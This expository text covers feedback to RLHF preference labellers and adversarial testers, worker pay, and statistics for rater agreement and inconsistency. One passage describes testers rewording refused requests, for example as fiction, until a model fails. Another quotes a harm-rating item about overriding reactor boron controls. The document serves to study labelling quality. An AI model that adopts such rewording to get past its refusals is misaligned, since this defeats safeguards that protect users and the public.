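# Feedback to preference labellers and adversarial testers, and the quality of their work

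## The work, the workers and what counts as feedback

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge the models' answers and to test the models for weaknesses. A preference labeller reads two or more answers to the same request and says which is better. An adversarial tester, or red-teamer, writes requests meant to make a model fail. "Rater" is the general word for anyone who labels, scores or compares items for pay. Developers train models on the labels and fix the weaknesses that testers find, so the quality of both kinds of work matters. Worker feedback, meaning information given to workers about their own output, is one way to improve that quality.

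In a single comparison, the labeller sees a conversation with a model and, below it, two possible replies. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces such a screen from Anthropic's early work on Claude, with room for notes and for a rating of the whole conversation. Suppose the request is one of Lambert's examples, a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One reply follows the instruction, while the other is a pleasant enough poem that begins "In circles bright" and ignores it. The labeller marks a point on a scale between "A is much better" and "B is much better". Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while others have eight and force a choice. "Better" only means better than the other reply, and both may be bad. The labeller then moves on to the next pair without being told whether the last choice was sound.

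An adversarial session runs longer and is harder to predict. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, includes a description of one by a former worker on the platform Outlier. The worker gets a two-hour slot and must continue the same task until the model fails. In practice, this means typing a request the model should refuse, reading the refusal, rewording the request, perhaps as fiction, and trying again. If the model has not failed by the end of the two hours, the worker is not paid for that time.

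Unlike the labeller, the tester usually sees at once whether an attempt worked. This is a kind of built-in feedback, but it is a poor guide to the value of the work, since the twentieth variation on a known trick also counts as a success. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six testing exercises and found that crowdsourced testers had time limits, and that some kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Subject experts had looser time limits and sometimes got versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

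### What one label does

Preference labels train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 article in *Biometrika* by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an audit framework for such labels, still cites:

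P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability, which is 50% when the rewards are equal. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the choices that labellers made. Developers often discard the finer distinctions in labellers' ratings. Lambert notes that even where labellers used an eight-point scale, developers reduced the result to a binary choice for the reward model.

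Suppose the reward model gives the goldfish poem that follows the letter rule a score of 2.2 and the other poem 0. Since σ(2.2) is about 0.90, the formula predicts that labellers will choose the first poem about 90% of the time. If the next labeller does, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.10, the difference between the predicted probability and 1. If a hurried labeller overlooks the rule and picks the other poem, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.90, so the wrong label has nine times as strong an effect as the right one.

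When 10 labels in 100 are wrong, the gap settles at 2.2, where these pulls cancel out because 90 × 0.10 equals 10 × 0.90. With 30 wrong labels in 100 on pairs like this one, the gap settles at about 0.85, so the reward model still ranks the poems correctly, but by a much smaller margin. With more than 50 wrong, it ranks them in the wrong order, and the language model learns that instructions about letters do not matter.

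The pattern of errors therefore matters as much as their number. Random errors mostly narrow the margin by which labellers prefer the better answer. Errors that labellers share can make most of the labels wrong for one type of pair, even when the overall error rate looks acceptable. Lambert lists several possible sources of shared error, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, whatever the opening words suggest, and answers that flatter the user's opinions. Reliability, the extent to which the same item gets the same label from different raters or from one rater at different times, doesn't protect against these errors, because labellers who all favour the longer answer will agree with each other. Their labels still lack validity, meaning that they don't capture what the developer wanted to know.

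### Who does the work

Some of this work goes through crowd platforms, where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI assistance, recruited people on Prolific at $12 an hour and required an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier jobs. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, Anthropic's 2022 assistant project relied mainly on American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), picked the most prolific of them, and did not filter by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. For its later Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, Anthropic says that several "data work platforms" manage the workers. Their tasks include both choosing preferred outputs and adversarial testing, so the same firms can supply both kinds of work.

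Many developers now hire workers through such firms, known as vendors. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity named 28 of them, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The 160 respondents, who answered between April and July 2025, reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Most were employees of a vendor, and part-timers were the largest group. The study gives two figures for the share of independent contractors, 19% and 23%. Only 30% of respondents were paid anything while they waited for tasks, and 53% took qualification tests without pay. The researchers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances, so these figures are better evidence that such terms exist than of how common they are.

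Pay elsewhere varies so much that an average for the whole workforce would mean little. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) puts average platform earnings there at $58.76 a month for 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. For *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset from Peking University, 30 full-time annotators worked a five-day week at an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage.

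The best-paid raters are specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits them for AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. It offered up to $45 an hour for a job advertised as video editing and up to $250 for dermatology. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer, and those hired must install time-tracking software. Many of them do more than compare answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors who write rubrics, the scoring guides developers use to train and evaluate models. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, cites Mercor's own figures, which put average pay on its platform at $111 an hour, against $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for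 simple tasks. Advertised rates may overstate what workers earn. The same report mentions a company that promised Swedish-language labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn spoke of pay as low as €3.

Workers can stay with a vendor longer than they stay on one task. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, median tenure with the current employer was one year, and 21% had stayed more than three years. But a GlobalLogic worker told the researchers that her tasks changed without warning after she had become good at judging a model's factual accuracy and tone, and that she now gets different tasks every day. Mercor's projects can last weeks or months. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early weeks spent largely on calibration and more of their data discarded than in later weeks.

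Many raters are short-term workers, who work by the task or the hour with no expectation of lasting employment, including some who are paid at a lawyer's rate. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a Mercor contractor, under the pseudonym Katya, whose project stopped two days after she started. A supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. AFP (2025) reports that most people who refine data for AI work under arrangements that can end from one day to the next.

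### Feedback and its neighbours

Two kinds of feedback are easy to confuse. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which is developers' name for the whole training method, the feedback goes from the labeller to the model. Worker feedback goes to the labeller from someone who has looked at the labeller's choices. A project can collect a million items of human feedback without giving its workers any feedback on their work.

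Managers also tend to group worker feedback with other ways of getting better work. A buyer can give everyone instructions in advance, limit further work to people who qualify by passing a test or scoring well, pay bonuses for good work, or dismiss workers. Workers don't learn what they did well or badly from any of these alone. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, makes similar distinctions. It treats selecting good workers and training workers as different strategies, and classes descriptions and incentives as properties of the task.

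The separation matters when someone claims that feedback worked. Suppose a team has ten raters, five who label 90% of items correctly and five who label 70% correctly, for an average of 80%. If a manager sends everyone their score and drops two of the weaker raters, the average rises to 82.5% even if nobody who remains has improved. If the manager also adds a bonus that week, any further rise might come from extra effort to earn it rather than from the scores.

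Real projects often mix feedback with pay and selection. When a requester on MTurk rejects a task, the worker learns that something was wrong and also loses the pay. Workers can learn even less from a suspension. Of the respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% had been suspended, and one MTurk worker complained that the platform never explains what happened. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools. Such dismissals may well improve the data, but they do so by selecting workers rather than by giving them feedback.

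An experiment can vary feedback while keeping instructions and pay the same. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues had MTurk workers write six product reviews each. All the workers read the same instructions, which included examples of strong and weak reviews, and earned $1.50 for a full set regardless of quality. An expert assessed one group's reviews, a second group assessed their own, and a third had no assessment. Workers in the first two groups could also revise their reviews.

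### Source, timing and content

Dow and colleagues sort feedback to crowd workers by who gives it, when it arrives and how detailed it is. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) adopts this scheme.

Feedback may come from an expert. In *OSINT Research Studios* (2024), crowds helped professional investigators search public sources, and the investigators commented on 112 of 196 submissions, mostly in a sentence or two asking for more depth or a change of direction. Peers can also give feedback, and *Crowd Guilds* (2016) proposes a platform on which workers assess each other's work and manage reputations together. Software is the fastest source. Players in *Feedback and Timing in a Crowdsourcing Game* (2016) sorted images by keyword and heard a "bing" or a "buzz" after each choice. Workers can also check their own work against a rubric, as one group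 did in the study by Dow and colleagues.

Feedback during the task reaches people while they still have the problem in mind, but a human reviewer has to keep pace with them. The expert in the review-writing experiment spent about 60 hours on assessments within seven days. Feedback after the task gives the reviewer more time, but by then the worker may have forgotten the details or moved to another employer. Software can avoid this trade-off only where someone has set the correct answer beforehand, as with gold items, which managers mix into the work to check or teach raters. Immediate feedback can also be wrong. In the image-sorting game, researchers deliberately gave one group of players the wrong signal half the time, and a preference project can give wrong feedback by accident if its reference answers are mistaken.

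The label "detailed" is too coarse to describe the content of feedback, because a long comment may contain no usable advice. Four types of content are worth distinguishing, shown here with invented examples for the goldfish comparison and for a testing session.

| Content | To a preference labeller | To an adversarial tester |
|---|---|---|
| A score | "You matched the reference label on 41 of 50 pairs." | "Three of your 20 attempts succeeded." |
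| The right answer | "The reference choice was A." | "Here is a prompt that did work." |
| An explanation | "Only A starts each sentence with g." | "The model refused because your request stated its purpose openly." |
| Advice on the next attempt | "Check every instruction in the request before you compare style." | "You have found this weakness six times. Try another kind of harm." |

The columns do not match perfectly, because a comparison can have a reference choice, whereas a testing task can have any number of successful prompts. A "right answer" to a testing task is therefore only one example, and a tester who copies it adds nothing new.

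Managers first need to know how good the work is, because they have nothing reliable to report back if they cannot tell a sound label from a poor one. They also need to know whether feedback improves the work, for which workers, and whether the improvement carries over to new items that the feedback never discussed, which researchers call transfer. Feedback methods from the professions assume that people stay long enough, and have enough paid time, to act on what they hear, but Katya had been on her project for two days when it stopped.

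## Measuring agreement between raters

Preference projects rarely have an answer key, so the simplest check on the labels is to give the same items to several people and compare their choices. This doesn't work for adversarial testers' prompts, since two different prompts can both be good. But several raters can judge whether the same prompt drew a harmful answer from the model, so agreement statistics apply to harm labels too.

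### Two raters

Suppose that two labellers, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ana chooses B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses and make the same choice on 75, so their raw agreement is 0.75. A project should calculate this figure first because it is easy to understand, but it makes raters look better than they are, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs.

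Cohen's κ (kappa), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent. Ana chose A on 55% of pairs and Ben on 50%, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of pairs and both choose B on 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. That makes p_e 0.50, and κ is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Ana and Ben reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

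The chance term, p_e, does not estimate how often Ana and Ben guessed. It would still be 0.50 even if they had thought hard about every pair.

Cohen's κ suits two raters who have each sorted every item into a fixed set of categories. A larger team can calculate κ for each pair of raters, which helps to find a rater who agrees poorly with all the others. Measuring agreement across the whole group requires a different statistic.

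### More raters, missing labels and scales

Fleiss's κ uses the same formula for three or more raters, but p_o becomes the share of rater pairs who agree, averaged over the items. Say three labellers judge 100 comparisons and are unanimous on 60. Each unanimous item scores 1, and the other 40 score 1/3 each because only one of the three pairs of labellers agrees. The average is 0.73, and if the labels overall split evenly between A and B, κ is 0.47. A vendor could describe these data as "60% agreement" (all three agree) or "73% agreement" (two labellers picked at random agree), so a buyer needs to know which figure the vendor is quoting.

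Fleiss's κ requires the same number of labels on every item. It also assumes that the raters for each item are drawn at random (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*). It is therefore better suited to a crowd platform that collects three labels per item than to a fixed team of three raters.

Many projects have gaps in their data because workers join late, leave early or skip items. Krippendorff's α (alpha) copes with gaps and with any number of raters, and Klie and colleagues recommend it for almost all circumstances. The formula works with disagreement instead of agreement:

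α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben, α is 0.501, almost the same as κ. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, calls the two mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete data in unordered categories. That is slightly inexact, because α calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's κ uses each rater's label frequencies separately. The difference between α and κ grows when those frequencies differ. If Ana chose A on 80 pairs and Ben on only 40, and they agreed on 50 pairs, κ would be 0.11 and α about −0.04. A manager who saw only one of these numbers would miss the obvious problem that Ana chooses A twice as often as Ben.

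The other advantage of α is that it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point preference scale, a plain category measure counts every mismatch equally. With squared distance, a mismatch between neighbouring points counts as 1 and one between opposite ends counts as 16. (Weighted κ does something similar for two raters.) Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better but produce values that are even harder to interpret. A project that reports α should therefore also report the distance measure it used.

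For numerical scores, such as a helpfulness rating from 1 to 10, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. James lists six versions, which can give different results for the same scores. Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 5 and 7 and another scores them 5, 7 and 9. The ordinary correlation is 1, and so is ICC(3,1), which measures only whether the raters are consistent. ICC(2,1), which also measures whether they give the same scores, is 0.67. If the project has a rule such as "discard answers below 6", only ICC(2,1) is useful. When different raters score each item, as on most crowd platforms, the right version is ICC(1,1) for single scores or ICC(1,k) for the average of k scores.

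| Measure | Data | Raters | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Always, next to another measure |
| Cohen's κ | Categories, no gaps | Two | The same two people label everything |
| Fleiss's κ | Categories, equal number of labels per item | Three or more | A changing crowd labels each item a fixed number of times |
| Krippendorff's α | Categories, ordered scales or numbers, with or without gaps | Two or more | Workers come and go, or near misses should count for less |
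| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | The project uses the scores themselves or their average |

### Rare labels

Harm labels are often lopsided because most answers are safe. Suppose two raters check 100 answers. Both call 90 safe and 2 harmful, and they disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of those harmful. Raw agreement is 0.92. But each rater called 94% of the answers safe, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and κ is only 0.29.

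*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which used language models as raters, reports raw agreement alongside κ and α because those two measures alone could not distinguish inconsistent judging from an artefact of the lopsided labels.

Another response is to change the chance term. Gwet's AC1, a newer measure, sets it for two categories at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of harmful labels. In this example the chance term is 0.113, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. The same hundred answers therefore score 0.29 on κ and 0.91 on AC1. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, found a similar gap in real data. They paid 46 contractors $35 an hour to judge how well documents answered search queries. The contractors judged the query fully resolved in only 11.8% of cases, and on that question κ was 0.411 and AC1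 was 0.846.

The low κ in the example reflects real disagreement about which answers are harmful, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an artefact and report the AC1. Of the 10 answers that at least one rater called harmful, both raters called only 2 harmful. The documentation for GATE, a toolkit for text analysis, suggests reporting agreement separately for each category. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of answers both raters called harmful, divided by the total number of harmful labels they gave, which is 4/12, or 0.33. Agreement on "safe" is 0.96. If the labels are meant to find harmful answers, the manager needs to know the 0.33 figure.

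Values of κ from batches with different shares of harmful answers aren't comparable either. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, with independent errors. Their κ would be about 0.58 on a batch where half the answers are harmful and 0.33 on a batch where 5% are. A manager who saw κ fall between months might blame the raters when only the mix of answers had changed.

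### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement matters mostly as a clue to accuracy. If two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability q on a two-way choice, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters is right when at least two of them are, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 93%.

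An agreement rate of 73% is realistic for this kind of work. Schmidt and colleagues calculated which of two lists of documents each contractor's grades favoured, and pairs of contractors agreed in 72.1% of cases. Choices between chatbot answers may be harder. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how people read the answers they compare, found that new annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. It cites an agreement rate of 63% from earlier work by Bai and colleagues. At 63% agreement, the formula implies that each rater is right about 75% of the time and a majority of three about 85% of the time.

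These estimates are best seen as optimistic. The formula has a second solution, in which both raters are right only 16% of the time, and agreement alone can't rule it out. Agreement also can't show whether the raters are equally good, because a rate of 73% could also come from one rater who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 76% of the time. Telling these cases apart takes an answer key or a model of each rater. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer, although some disagreements are a matter of taste.

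The larger problem is that raters often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one pair in ten, the worse answer is much longer and every labeller prefers it. For overall agreement to be 73%, the labellers need to agree on only 70% of the remaining pairs, which by the formula means each is right on about 82% of them. Their accuracy over all the pairs is then 73% instead of 84%. A majority of three is right 82% of the time instead of 93%, and adding more labellers with the same weakness cannot raise that above 90%.

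Uneven difficulty has a similar effect even without a shared bias. If half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses, labellers agree 75% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 85% for each labeller and 94% for a majority of three. The true accuracy is 75% in both cases, because a majority vote is no better than a single guess on the hard pairs. Copying also raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

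### The reliability of pooled labels

Many projects collect several labels per item and train on the average or the majority. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers usually still report the reliability of a single rater, which understates the reliability of the data they use. They had crowd workers repeat a well-known exercise in which people score 353 pairs of words for similarity, running it twice with 13 scores per pair each time. When they compared the two rounds, reliability was 0.574 using one score per pair from each round and 0.940 using the average of 13.

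For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts this gain from the reliability of a single score, r:

reliability of the average of k scores = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946, close to what Wong and Paritosh found. It also fits the grades that Schmidt and colleagues collected on a scale from 0 to 4. Single grades had an α of 0.571, from which the formula predicts 0.80 for an average of three, and they measured 0.802 for panels of at least three. The gain from each added rater shrinks quickly, so getting from 0.80 to 0.90 would take about seven raters per document instead of three.

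Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for the reliability of majority votes, but a project can measure it directly by having two separate panels label the same items and calculating κ between the two sets of majority labels. If individual raters agree on 73% of pairs and the two labels are equally common, their κ is 0.46. If their errors are also independent, the κ between two panels of three would be about 0.74. The κ between panels only measures whether a new panel would reproduce the labels, not whether they are right.

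Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, which is particularly important for a project that gives its workers feedback. The pooled figure describes the data that the developer will use, but it can be high even when the individual raters who would receive the feedback are doing poor work.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

The most common thresholds for κ come from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, who called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff was much stricter about α. He treated values below 0.667 as unreliable and values from there to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions, and later said that 0.9 would be a better minimum than 0.8. A score of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" by Landis and Koch's standard but unreliable by Krippendorff's. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports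 an α of 0.25 for its annotators and describes it as "fair".

Klie and colleagues call these boundaries arbitrary and say they have no theoretical foundation. However, they report that Artstein and Poesio have found Krippendorff's limits to work well.

A κ threshold can be judged by converting it into rater accuracy. For evenly split two-way choices with independent errors, κ equals (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that each rater is correct. A minimum of 0.8 therefore requires raters who are right about 95% of the time, and 0.667 requires about 91%. Few preference projects are likely to reach that accuracy with single labels. Whether they need to depends on how many labels they pool and what they use them for. Klie and colleagues suggest setting a target in advance, based on a pilot with experts or earlier studies of similar tasks, which seems more sensible than relying on descriptive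 labels from 1977.

The adjectives are even less useful when samples are small. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for Ana and Ben's κ of 0.50 is roughly 0.33 to 0.67 by the usual approximation, which covers everything from "fair" to "substantial". For the 100 harm labels, the interval runs from below zero to about 0.76. As a rule of thumb, Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items for a margin of ±0.05, but they assume an agreement value of 0.8. At a κ of 0.50, the same margin requires about 1,150 comparisons.

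### How dataset papers report agreement

Klie and colleagues also examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Of the papers with human annotators, 156 (52%) reported agreement figures. About 11% of the papers that measured agreement gave only the raw percentage.

About half the time, researchers stated an agreement value without interpreting it. Others chose their own adjectives to describe it, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Many values were also based on little data. Of the 91 calculated from a subset of the dataset, 47 used 200 items or fewer, and 26 of those used 100 or fewer. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values.

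Some papers used Cohen's κ with more than two annotators per item. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) criticises earlier work in its own field for the same thing, and describes a more serious problem in a 2019 study. That study's author first dropped the sentences on which crowd workers had reached no majority, then reported κ values of 0.48 to 0.86 between groups of workers on the rest. Such values are weak evidence of how well a single worker would do on the full set, because the hardest items have been removed and each label is a majority vote.

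Dropping items that raters disagree on from the training data may not help much. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked 50 people to judge each pair of movements by a simulated walking figure. Training only on the pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the figure's performance. Comparing movements is very different from comparing chatbot answers, so this is weak evidence about language models.

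The survey by Klie and colleagues also has limits. Its first author did all the labelling, which took more than 100 hours, so there is no agreement figure for the survey's own labels. It covers papers from leading venues, which probably makes annotation practice look better than it is, and leaves out the private datasets that vendors produce for AI developers. Only 8% of the papers with human annotators mentioned giving them feedback on their work, though the researchers suspect many more projects did so.

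Even fewer papers estimated an error rate (18%) than reported agreement. An error rate is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it is easy to get wrong. The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 items and put the error rate at about 6.7%. A later team inspected every item and found 23.9%. A random sample of 300 should have come within about three percentage points of the true rate, so most of the gap probably comes from the two teams defining errors differently. Klie and colleagues instead present it as a lesson about small samples.

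## Deciding which disagreements are errors

Both error rates and feedback depend on first deciding what counts as an error. A manager who tells labellers they are wrong whenever they disagree with the majority or an expert will correct some real mistakes. But labellers will also learn to drop sound judgements and guess what other people will choose.

Disagreements between labellers have at least six possible causes.

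| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The labeller chose in a few seconds and chooses differently on a second look | Tell the labeller, and check the workload and time limits |
| Misreading the guideline | The labeller's reason contradicts a clear rule | Explain the rule, using the item the labeller got wrong |
| Ambiguous guideline | Careful labellers cite the same rule for opposite choices | Rewrite the rule and relabel the affected items |
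| Missing expertise | The choice depends on a claim that the labeller can't check | Send the item to a specialist or supply a reference |
| Different values | Labellers know the rule and the facts, and give steady but opposed reasons | Keep both labels, or set a policy and announce it |
| No settled preference | The labeller switches between answers and has no firm reason for either | Allow ties or "unsure", or drop the item |

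Only the first two are mistakes by the worker, and even inattention may be the fault of a manager who set an impossible pace. Missing expertise is a mistake in assigning the work. A labeller who can't tell whether a drug dose is safe won't learn to from a message about one wrong answer.

Disagreements caused by ambiguous guidelines are hard to tell apart from those caused by different values, because in both cases careful people disagree for good reasons. The simplest test is to clarify the guideline and ask the labellers again. If the disagreement disappears, the guideline was probably the cause; otherwise, the labellers probably want different things from the model.

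### Four types of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before combining them. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people readily answer survey questions on which they have no opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, although the rater's view may not be fully formed. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight,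 improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the process or screen raters when they find artefacts, and train models on genuine preferences.

They propose four tests to tell these types apart:

- Show a rater the same item again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the two answers. A rater who keeps choosing whichever comes first is probably taking a shortcut.
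- Compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Answers that don't fit together suggest that the rater has no clear position.

None of the four tests detects raters who interpret a criterion differently but apply it consistently. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, and all three could pass every test. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements, or testing statistically whether items work differently for different groups. None of the three labellers has made a mistake, so the remedy is to define "helpful" or to ask about each quality separately.

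The tests also can't identify a cause on their own. A rater who changes an answer may have had no preference, misread the item the first time or thought of something new. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and very unstable constructed preferences can look identical in the data, so they relied partly on the content of each item to tell the two apart.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

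The first analysis used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In 136 cases, the same rater's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of these involved matching answers, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers. The more useful evidence is the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical, where the scores differed by 35 points on average.

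Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because nobody could plausibly have such varied feelings about a greeting. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A single rater also gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's question, which the researchers put down to careless reading or confusion about the task.

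These proportions don't show how common each type is in PRISM, because the researchers selected only cases with differing scores. The classification also depends on their view of whether a person could have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost automatically from that approach. Some of these inconsistencies may have come from inattention. In four of the published examples, one score is exactly 50, which a hurried rater might give to anything. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures for that group.

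The second analysis used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three pairs equivalent. In those three, a rater's scores for the two requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of cases.

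A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these "inconsistencies" may be reasonable disagreements with that person. The average scores for the two reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that many raters saw a difference between them. Some raters may also have lacked expertise. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor may react to the word "alarms" and miss the danger in the other request. If so, a short explanation of reactor safety, or a specialist rater, would help more than a warning about inconsistency.

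### What happens when a project removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and each theme of harm, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

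Both figures need qualification. The 13 points are the gap in average harm ratings between raters below the median ratio and raters above it. If the two halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the analysis in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Majority labels flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got from these counts to 18.6%, and they report no comparison with removing a random half of the raters, which would probably flip some labels too.

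The result suggests that filtering can change safety labels, but it isn't evidence that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

Another problem is that the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different requests, not whether the rater contradicts earlier answers. Suppose two raters score five requests about animal cruelty. One gives all five a 90, while the other gives 20 to a question about recognising abuse and 95 to a request for help in committing it. If their scores vary equally overall, the second rater gets the higher ratio despite having made a sensible distinction.

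Raters with high ratios were much more lenient on average (the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65). This may be partly because strict raters tend to score most harmful requests close to 100, which leaves their scores within a theme little room to vary, while more lenient raters use more of the scale. A project that removed raters with high ratios would therefore remove many lenient ones and unintentionally make its safety policy stricter.

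The evidence on demographic groups is more reassuring, since characteristics such as race, sex, age, education, income and politics explained little of the variation in the ratio among 97 PluriHarms raters. The researchers could not rule out small effects, though, and another project might have different raters. A manager who uses such a filter should compare the backgrounds and average strictness of the raters it keeps with those of the raters it removes.

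Filtering by consistency can also remove honest uncertainty. In the one PRISM case classed as genuine, a rater gave 63 and then 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The rater may have been unsure whether a chatbot should take political positions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. They also advise reviewing flagged raters individually before excluding any, which could show a manager that the problem lies in the guideline.

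### How the question affects the label

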